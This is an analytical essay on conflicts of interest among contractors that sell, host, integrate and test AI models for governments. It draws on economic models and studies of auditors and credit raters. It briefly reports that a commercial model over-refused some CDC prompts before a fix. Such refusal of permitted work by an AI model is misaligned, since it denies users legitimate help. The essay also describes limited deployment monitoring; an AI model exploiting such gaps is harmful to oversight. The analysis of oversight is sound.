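# Contractors Between Governments and AI Developers: Do Their Ties to Vendors Weaken Oversight?

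## The firms between governments and AI developers

Governments often buy artificial intelligence (AI) from companies that did not make it. A reseller may hold the contract, a cloud company may run the model on its own servers, and a consultancy may have advised the agency on which model to choose. These are all intermediaries, meaning firms or bodies that sell, advise on, test, install or run an AI developer's system for a government. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many intermediaries also earn money from developers, so when an agency asks one whether a system is safe, the intermediary may have a financial interest in saying yes.

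### What intermediaries do

Resellers hold government contracts through which agencies can order other companies' software, and they keep a margin on each sale. Consultancies advise agencies for a fee, for instance on which tasks to give to AI and what to require of vendors. System integrators combine models, software and the agency's data into a working system. Hosts run the model on computers and networks that the government has approved. Cleared contractors, whose staff and premises the government has approved for classified work, supply people who work in agency offices alongside civil servants, sometimes for years. Evaluators test models and report what they find.

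The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's common purchasing, sorted such firms by role in a draft contract clause of June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft distinguished the developer from the "system operator" that hosts the model, the "system integrator" that adapts it to a particular use and the "service provider" that delivers the finished application. None of these roles fits a firm that only advises or only tests. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA dropped the definitions from the final clause, which took effect on October 19.

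A company can fit more than one of these categories. Google trains models and rents out computing power, and the Pentagon buys both from it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) list Google among four suppliers of the Pentagon's cloud infrastructure and among four developers that the Pentagon engaged in July 2025 to prototype AI agents. An integrator may also resell the model it installs and later test the updates.

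### Why governments use them

The Pentagon's vetting agency examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer without a clearance can reach classified work sooner through a firm that already has one.

The model also has to run on systems approved for government use. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, authorized Anthropic's model, Claude, in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified work. Classified networks require separate approval. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon conceded in 2018 that its "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems" were falling behind its need for data and AI, and it turned to commercial cloud companies to fix the problem.

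Agencies prefer to order through a contract vehicle, a standing agreement whose terms the government has already settled, because starting a new competition takes a long time. NASA runs one of the largest for information technology. Its latest version has more than 2,000 awards and accepts orders until October 2036, according to *Friday Flash* (2026), the newsletter of the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association. A developer with no place on such a vehicle can sell through a company that has one.

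Pay and expertise explain much of the remaining reliance on contractors. Federal salary scales stop far below what AI companies offer experienced engineers, and few people know how to test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor sets its own salaries and can hire some of these people. But they have mostly gained their experience at AI developers or in work for them, so the same shortage makes it hard for agencies to find a contractor with no connection to the industry.

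### One model's route to an agency

Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security users. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These details come from the California court's order, which lists the facts about access as undisputed. The court ruled for Anthropic in a dispute over its usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with the model). In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in a parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

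Anthropic trains and tests the model, so at first it probably knows more than anyone about where the model goes wrong. Once the Pentagon has the model, Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses it, so its usage policy binds the department only by contract. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

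The developer therefore learns of most failures only if somebody reports them. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with outside partners and the government to fix the problem.

How much the firms between governments and AI developers can see depends on how they have set up the system. Typically, prompts pass through the cloud host's machines, and whether the host's staff can read them depends on encryption, access controls and the contract. GSA's final clause lets hosts and support firms access government data "only to the extent necessary" for the work, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In this arrangement, the host can tell that a server has failed but cannot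 readily tell that an answer was wrong. It sees test results only if someone shares them, and it knows only its own contract terms.

The software platform runs on the host's systems. It provides the user interface, controls who can open which files, and commonly keeps logs of prompts and answers. Complaints tend to reach the platform firm first. The firm is also well placed to see the terms on both sides, since it accepts the developer's usage policy and sells to the agency. For Claude Gov, the platform partners agreed to a version of the usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

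The integrator comes next. It writes the model's standing instructions, chooses the documents the model can search and sets its limits. Toh and Ayoub report that a team led by the software company Applied Intuition in a Pentagon drone contest plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. An integrator on such a project would see its own test prompts and many of the failures that never reach users. It would usually also write the acceptance report, and so decide how much of this the agency reads. It knows its own subcontract but may never see the developer's agreement with the platform firm.

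The agency's analyst, at the end of the chain, sees her own prompts and the answers. She will notice a refusal, but a plausible error or a pattern spread over a thousand colleagues' sessions is harder to catch. Her agency can run its own tests and read contractors' reports. Its contracting officer can read the main contract with the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government and answers for its subcontractors, but the agreements behind that contract are harder to see. An earlier draft of the clause, in GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined a service provider as a firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI system "but is not a party to the contract". *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that some third-party AI providers may not even know that they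 are supporting a federal contract.

GSA's final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety. It also requires the contractor to report within seven calendar days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or degrades its performance. But a contractor that only resells the model depends on someone else to tell it about the change. BSA (2026), a software trade group, told GSA in July that firms that only deliver a model as a service would probably be unable to comply with the draft.

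The prime contractor must pass the clause's duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. An Nvidia executive had urged in a comment that Will quotes that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That is sensible for privacy, but on a literal reading, the duties could fail to reach a developer that supplies a model and never handles the data, even though that developer is the firm best placed to know that a new version is worse.

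### Ties and conflicts of interest

A tie is any income, ownership, partnership, resale right or prospective work that links an intermediary to an AI developer or another vendor. Prospective work counts because a firm may avoid offending a company it hopes to work for. A safety assessment is any test, review or certification that a government relies on to judge whether a system is safe, secure or fit for use. Examples include a laboratory's search for dangerous capabilities, a FedRAMP authorization, and a two-page note in which an integrator states that the new version works as well as the old one.

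Under US procurement law, a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business may bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The rules have hardly changed since the 1960s, and much of the guidance comes from decisions on protests by losing bidders, according to *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A revision proposed in January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), defines three kinds of conflict. The AI examples that follow are invented.

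*Unequal access to information* means that the government has given a firm information that would help it win a contract and that other bidders lack. Suppose an integrator runs an agency's trial of three chatbots and sees the security test results for all of them. A year later, it bids for the full contract in partnership with one of the three developers, knowing the weaknesses of the other two chatbots.

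*Biased ground rules* means that a firm, in its work on one government contract, has influenced the requirements or the scoring for another. For example, a consultancy that holds resale rights to one developer's model might draft the tests that a model must pass. It might give heavy weight to summarizing long documents, which that developer's model does well, and leave out resistance to malicious instructions hidden in those documents, which the model does badly. The definition covers skewing "whether intentionally or not", so it applies even if the consultancy meant no harm.

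*Impaired objectivity* means a firm has a financial or other interest that may keep its advice from being impartial. For example, a cleared contractor might have to judge whether a model update is safe for sorting visa applications while earning a third of its revenue from installing the same developer's models elsewhere in government.

Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly harm the other bidders. Impaired objectivity matters most for safety, and it harms the government directly because the government gets worse advice. But biased ground rules can harm the government too. In the consultancy's case, the firm that wrote the rules also determined which faults anyone would look for.

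### When a tie becomes a distortion

A firm with ties to a vendor may still report honestly. The proposed rule says that a contractor's theoretical ability to act in bad faith is no basis for finding a conflict, and even a real conflict is only a risk that something will go wrong. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a research summary, describes a study of 19 leading economists who had taken clear positions on the regulation of financial firms. Fifteen had received money from such firms, and few disclosed it. The study could not show that the money had biased their analyses; the firms may have sought out economists who already agreed with them.

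The same ambiguity applies to AI contractors. A company that has spent two years installing a developer's models has a reason to judge them leniently, but it also knows where they fail.

To show that a tie distorted a report, one needs some idea of what the firm would have reported without it. If a finding was changed, the evidence could be a draft in which the testers rated a fault as serious and a final version in which they rated it as minor, with no new test in between. Softened wording is harder to attribute to the tie, because editors also tone reports down for good reasons. It would help to compare reports on the same system by assessors with and without ties. If nobody looked for a problem, there is no draft finding to compare, so the evidence would be a test plan that omits something other assessors routinely check or, better, an email explaining the omission.

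A biased assessment is only one reason a government may not know about a system's faults. When a finding is biased, the assessor either judged the evidence too kindly or avoided collecting it, and a tie to the vendor is the obvious cause to suspect.

A sound finding may also never reach the government. For example, an engineer at an integrator might see the model invent sources, fix what she can and tell the platform firm under a confidentiality agreement, without anyone at the agency hearing of it. The contractor's tie to the vendor can cause this, but so can a long chain of subcontracts in which no one has a duty to pass on bad news. The refusals at the CDC were easier for the agency to learn about because its own staff ran into them.

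Finally, the government may have lost the ability to judge systems for itself, which can happen even if every contractor is honest. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. They also report that it has sharply cut back department-wide testing of major weapons systems. An agency that cannot judge systems for itself cannot tell a careful assessment from a flattering one, and it would depend on contractors just as much if none of them had ties to vendors.

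## Why a tie to a vendor could change an assessment

Since the 1980s, economists have studied a version of this problem, in which a supervisor gains by siding with the person they were hired to watch. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) set out the basic model. An agent does work for a principal who cannot judge it, and a supervisor who can judge it reports to the principal. In AI procurement, the government is the principal, the developer or other vendor is the agent, and the intermediary is the supervisor. Tirole's examples include a government agency with a contractor and a subcontractor.

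### When a supervisor gains by keeping quiet

Tirole illustrates the model with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer checks a sample. The owner can see that the parts have arrived, but not whether they are faulty. If only the owner pays the engineer, a flat wage solves the problem. The engineer earns the same whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's count of faulty parts.

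This arrangement stops working once the worker can reward the engineer privately. The worker earns more when the engineer counts fewer faults, and the two can share the extra. Tirole calls these rewards hidden transfers and expects most to take forms other than money. In AI contracting, they might be early access to a new model or a subcontract on the developer's next project. The government may know about these favours, but it cannot adjust its own payments to offset them.

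The order of the contracts matters too. A prime contractor may settle terms with a developer after signing with the government, so the main contract cannot take those terms into account. In the factory example, the owner gets all the engineer's information by paying his wage if every contract is in the open. If a private deal comes later, the owner gets none of it, however much he pays, and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole calls this result extreme because the owner sees only delivery. An owner who can observe some sign of quality, such as customers' complaints, can make the engineer's pay depend on it.

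The government can also try to outbid the vendor by rewarding the intermediary for reporting a fault. If the vendor would lose an amount B were the government to learn of the fault, it would spend up to B on favours to keep the fault quiet. But a favour is worth less to the intermediary than it costs the vendor, only a fraction k of the cost, so the reward has to exceed k × B. If the vendor stands to lose £10 million and k is 0.3, the reward has to exceed £3 million. This assumes that the intermediary can hide a fault but cannot invent one. If it could invent faults, a large enough reward would produce reports of them in every system, good or bad, so it makes sense for the government to pay only for faults that it can check.

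Such a reward is less effective if the intermediary has agreed not to monitor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a side payment to stop monitoring. For AI, this would mean a test plan that leaves out tests likely to embarrass the vendor.

Tirole also argued that long relationships help these coalitions by making it easier for each side to keep its part of the bargain. He saw this as one reason organizations use consulting firms, which work with them only temporarily. An integrator that has installed the same developer's models for years no longer offers that advantage.

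### Reputation against repeat business

Unlike Tirole's supervisor, credit rating agencies have a reputation to protect. They grade bonds and similar investments by the risk of default, and the issuers pay them for the grades. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models the choice an agency faces when its analysis points to a bad investment. If it gives a bad rating, it earns no fee, because the issuer will not pay to publish one, but it keeps its future profits. If it gives a good rating, it collects the fee but puts those profits at risk, because investors who discover the deception after a default will ignore its ratings from then on.

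Suppose the agency's analysis is right with probability e and a bad investment defaults with probability d. An inflated rating is then exposed with probability e × d, and inflating is profitable when the fee is greater than e × d × R, where R is the agency's future profits. With invented values of 0.9 for e and 0.2 for d, the agency inflates for any fee above 18% of R. In practice the threshold would be lower, since the model assumes investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied.

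A rating agency earns more from inflating ratings when more investors take them at face value, because sceptical investors recognise an inflated rating. In a 2010 version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues added that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that returns often or brings larger deals. A second agency may make the problem worse, since the issuer can get two ratings and publish the better one.

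A developer that commissions its own safety tests is in much the same position as the issuer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. An integrator's position is a little different because the government pays for its report, while its income from the vendor comes from other work. But it too must weigh that income against the harm it would suffer from exposure.

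The integrator may also have built the system it is assessing. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) models an agency that both designs and rates securities, some of them for investors who may only buy above a minimum grade. In the model, raising that minimum increased ratings inflation. A public body that may only use certified AI systems resembles those investors, so a stricter certification standard could give the integrator more reason to inflate its assessment.

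Rating agencies have long replied that getting caught inflating ratings would ruin their business. Standard & Poor's told the US securities regulator in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". But Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in *Rating the raters* that concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. In their model, an agency that depends on such products always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. By analogy, a firm whose only income comes from assessing AI would be a greater worry than one that does so as a sideline.

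Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, argues that a credit rating agency may want two reputations, a public one for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers. The reputation for leniency is most valuable where there are few issuers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a testing firm that they all regarded as difficult could quickly run out of clients.

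### A worked case

The following case is invented. An integrator has tested a model for sorting benefit claims and found a serious fault. It expects future income from the model's developer of V = £2 million, and it puts the chance that a candid report would cost it that income at q = 0.3. If it softens the report instead, there is a chance p that the government will catch it, at a loss of L = £5 million. Candour then costs the firm q × V, or £600,000, on average, and softening costs it p × L. A firm that cares only about money softens the report if

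q × V > p × L.

With these numbers, softening pays whenever p is below 0.12.

Getting caught takes several steps, so p can easily be that low. If the fault has a 50% chance of causing a visible failure, the agency then has a 50% chance of tracing the failure to the model, and it has a 40% chance of showing that the integrator knew, then p = 0.10. The kind of reward discussed above would go on the right-hand side of the inequality. At p = 0.10, softening costs £500,000 on average, so a reward of slightly more than £100,000 for a documented fault would make softening the less profitable choice.

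Secrecy lowers p, because fewer people can rerun the tests or compare findings. It also lowers L, because other clients do not hear about a classified failure. If L falls to £2 million, softening is profitable at any p below 0.3. V may be larger in classified work, where a developer has few cleared firms to choose from and each can expect more of the business. But having few alternatives also makes the developer slower to drop a firm that annoys it, which reduces q.

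An agency with little expertise of its own is less likely to trace a failure to the model. If its chance of doing so is 20% instead of 50%, p falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The agency will also contract out more of its AI work, which raises V for firms on good terms with the developer. L is probably smaller, because the agency may not be able to manage without the firm that misled it.

Having many government clients can strengthen or weaken an integrator's incentive to soften a report. Suppose the integrator installs the developer's models at four agencies, so that V is £8 million. If all four would drop the integrator after a scandal, L is £20 million and the threshold for p stays at 0.12. If only the agency that received the report would react, L remains £5 million and softening pays at any p below 0.48. More users are also more likely to run into the fault, which raises p if the agencies tell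 each other about it.

### Why a firm might report honestly anyway

For a large firm, £5 million may be far too low an estimate of L. If a consultancy stood to lose £50 million of work in other fields, softening an assessment would pay only if p were below 0.012. Bolton and colleagues mention Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and collapsed in 2002, as a case of severe punishment, but they note that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis.

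Lawsuits also did little to deter the rating agencies. By 2009 the agencies had won most of the cases against them, arguing that ratings are free speech and pointing to their disclaimers. A government contractor faces more legal risk, because it owes its client duties under a contract and US law allows the government to recover triple damages for knowingly false claims. But it is difficult to prove that a contractor knew a rating of "moderate risk" was false.

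The inequality also leaves out conscience. Many engineers would refuse to sign a report they believed was false, whatever the consequences for their employer. Softening a finding usually requires several people to cooperate, and any of them might object or complain to the client.

Another objection is that firms close to a vendor may be better at the job. An integrator that has installed a model at ten agencies has seen it fail in ways that an outsider would not think to test, and it may have information that the developer does not publish. In another invented example, a firm with ties finds 80% of a model's serious faults and reports three quarters of those, while an independent firm finds 50% and reports them all. The government hears about 60% of the faults from the first firm and 50% from the second. This comparison overstates the first firm's advantage if the faults it leaves out are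 the worst ones, which may well be the case because those would harm the vendor most.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured this trade-off among the scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. According to an earlier working paper by Li, she linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She judged quality by the resulting publications and their citations, including those from projects that the agency had turned down.

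Applicants with reviewers in their own field might be better scientists, so Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. Each additional permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. The reviewers were therefore biased, but they were also better at recognizing good work in their own field. Li estimated that removing the influence of these connections would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%. In the published version, she concludes that the benefits of expertise weakly outweigh the harm from bias.

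This is a good reason not to insist on assessors with no connections, although the cases differ. A grant reviewer favours her own field, but the applicant does not pay her and she sits on a committee of several dozen, whereas an integrator may write the acceptance report alone. Also, in Li's theoretical model, the committee ignores a reviewer's advice once her bias passes a certain level, because it can then learn nothing from the advice, however much she knows.

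### Bias without intent

Reports can also end up too favourable when everyone is honest. If three testers examine the same model, ordinary error might lead them to give it safety scores of 64, 70 and 76. If the developer publishes only the highest score, or gives its next contract to the tester who awarded it, the government sees 76. Bond issuers chose among rating agencies in this way. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

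Sincere people also misjudge things. Assessors have to decide how many wrong answers in a thousand are acceptable, and whether a strange answer shows a fault in the model or a badly written prompt. An engineer who has spent two years making a model work may give it the benefit of the doubt each time without noticing. Li quotes a grant reviewer in neurotoxicology who said, presumably sincerely, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." The threat of losing L deters a firm from writing what it knows to be false, but it does little to stop an engineer from writing a mistaken report that she believes.

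### What the evidence should look like

If ties distort assessments, firms with more income at stake should give milder reports on the same system. The difference should be largest where the finding is a matter of judgement and nobody will check it, and small where anyone can rerun the test. The problem should therefore be worse in classified programmes and in agencies without their own testers.

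Li's work suggests a way to tell expertise from bias. An assessor that merely knows a developer's models better than an outsider does should rate the good models higher than the outsider would and the bad ones lower. An assessor biased toward the developer should rate both higher.

Unintended bias, unlike deliberate softening of an assessment, would leave no altered drafts as evidence, but it should show up in experiments even when participants have every reason to be accurate.

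The theory also depends on vendors punishing candour, or on firms believing that they will. If firms that report serious faults generally keep their work with the vendor, and expect to, then q is close to zero and even a very large V gives them little reason to soften their findings.

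## Experiments on assessors with a stake in the result

The best evidence on these predictions comes from outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, that changed who chose and paid the auditors who checked factories' pollution.

### When polluters paid their own auditors

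Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired a private firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

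The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of the plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

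Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

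The new rules cut false readings of this kind by about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution, since they reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit and the engineers found only 14% there. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited plants under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the improvement.

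The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where they expected the regulator to act.

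The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. One hint is that reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, though the researchers had not randomized the timing. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after seeing the engineers visit those plants. Paying auditors more without checking their work would probably have achieved little, because they could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings.

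Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking for its audit scheme in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the rechecking began to collude with the auditors.

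The trial applies most directly to a developer that hires its own safety testers, and proposals to assign or pay AI evaluators centrally rest on similar reasoning. It is less informative about an integrator that reports to an agency. The agency already chooses and pays the integrator, so two of the four changes are partly in place. The integrator still has other income from the developer, and random assignment would not remove that tie if every qualified integrator worked for the same developer. Re-measurement applies better to integrators. An agency could have a second team rerun a random fifth of an integrator's tests, which would raise the chance of catching a softened report whatever the source of the tie.

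### Paying for accuracy when the answer is a judgement

The Gujarat auditors reported physical quantities, and most of the false figures were probably deliberate. An assessor deciding whether a model's strange answer is a serious fault has no instrument to read and must rely on judgment. Three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) suggest that rewarding accuracy improves assessments much less when they depend on judgment.

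In the first experiment, auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sporting goods chain had counted all the fees for its lifetime memberships as income in the first year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor did so in 21%. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

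The effect was modest and came from a weak prompt. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had no neutral group, so the company's auditors may have been too lenient, or the investor's too strict.

The other two experiments paid for accuracy. In each, 112 people recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh negotiated the sale of an invented company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. This gave agents who had only been exaggerating for their clients a reason to report what they believed. On average, though, the sellers' agents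 privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Some agents had a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some depended on the client for further business. Their private estimates did not differ significantly between these arrangements. But there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is therefore poor evidence that the size of a financial interest does not matter, though it is better evidence that a fixed fee alone does not make an assessor neutral.

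In the third experiment, every agent had a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client in near silence, and some first chatted with the client about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides' agents again gave different figures in private, $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

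People knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the right figure, but only 25% were. An assessor's signed statement that they feel impartial is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, even if it is sincere.

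These experiments have an obvious weakness, since the prize was only $3 and nobody risked a lawsuit or a career. Moore and colleagues accept that the lack of punishment may limit how far their results apply, and that agents may have stuck to their earlier figures to look consistent. The second possibility is a concern for AI contracting too. An integrator often recommends a model in its bid, spends a year making it work and then writes the acceptance report, so it would also have to contradict itself to report a serious fault.

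Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, and the contrast with the laboratory probably has two causes. The first is that engineers in Gujarat could check one pollution reading against another. The second is that the new rules there had taken away the plant's power to hire and fire its auditor, while the laboratory agents were still working for one side when they gave their private estimates. An AI assessment usually contains both checkable findings and judgements. A second team can repeat a count of how often a model refuses a fixed set of prompts. Whether those refusals make the model unfit for a crisis hotline is a judgement, and paying an assessor for accuracy on it requires someone to decide what the accurate answer was.

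### When S&P began charging issuers

Bond ratings provide evidence over a longer period, from a real market with large sums at stake. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then made the same change. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

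While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. In a summary of their paper, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy or in the bonds is an unlikely explanation. The rise was confined to bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer was weaker and had more to gain from a good grade. The theory predicts this pattern if income affects ratings.

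S&P's switch was still only one change at one company, and S&P chose when to make it. Higher ratings are also not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the switches by both agencies and finds that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher later profits, and that agencies charging issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. The paper suggests this is because a contract with the issuer gave the agency access to information that outsiders lacked.

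Both accounts could be partly right, because the same contract can give an assessor inside information and also put them under pressure to be lenient. Li measured a similar trade-off among grant reviewers.

Ratings may be inflated even when their users pay for them instead of the issuers, and a government that pays for its own assessment is in the users' position. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but cannot easily hold them under regulations that depend on ratings, so a better rating suits them. The paper is a draft and the evidence is indirect, but something similar could plausibly happen in government. An official who has promised a working system by the end of the year may want a clean acceptance report as much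 as the developer does, and the official's agency is paying for that report.

### When the tie is other business

The Gujarat auditors, the laboratory agents and the rating agencies all worked for someone with a stake in the result, but an integrator's tie to a developer usually lies in its other business. The nearest well-studied parallel is an accounting firm that audits a company and also sells it consulting. The US Congress first considered limiting such sales in the 1970s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, but researchers had little data until the securities regulator required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

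Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) were among the first to use the disclosures. Their working paper, *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, drew on statements that companies filed between February and June 2001. They looked for two signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One was profit only slightly above expectations, and the other was large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends more on managers' estimates than on cash received or spent. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more of both signs. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less, so high fees alone do not explain the result.

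Ashbaugh and colleagues challenged this finding the following year, after adjusting the accruals measure for each company's performance. A company whose business is changing quickly may have unusual accruals and also need more consulting, even if the auditor has done nothing wrong. With the adjustment, their results differed from those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the original result depended on research design choices and that there was no systematic evidence that auditors gave up their independence for consulting fees.

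Neither study could observe what an auditor would have concluded without the consulting income. Both inferred leniency from company accounts, which depend on managers, business conditions and accounting rules as well as on the auditor. These other influences could hide a weak effect or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist. The dispute leaves the question open, and the study by Frankel and colleagues is not enough on its own to prove that side business corrupts assessors.

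Rating agencies also sell consulting, and they allow a better comparison because several agencies often rate the same company. Since 2010, India has required agencies to disclose which of the companies they rate also buy other services from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. All the agencies had a similar interest in rating fees, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of selling other services.

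Agencies that sold consulting to a company rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The gap grew with the amount paid. It was roughly one notch when a company had split ratings and another agency had placed it just below a grade that matters for regulation, though Baghai and Becker advise caution about that figure because of how they had to select the cases. The effect appeared even though the agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries, behind internal barriers meant to protect the analysts who set the ratings.

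Among companies with the same rating, those that bought consulting were more likely to default within a year. Their higher ratings were therefore inaccurate, which should not have happened if the consulting had simply taught the agencies more about their clients. This is a more demanding test than the audit studies could apply, because a default shows whether the assessor was too generous.

A company might give its consulting work to whichever rating agency already rates it most favorably, which would also link payments to lenient ratings. Baghai and Becker found that the previous year's payments predicted current ratings, which fits the idea that money affects ratings, but long relationships could produce the same pattern. If AI developers choose as partners the integrators who already think well of their models, government agencies that rely on those partners will get generous assessments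 even if payments have no effect on the integrators' judgment. Forbidding the payments would then leave the generous assessors in place.

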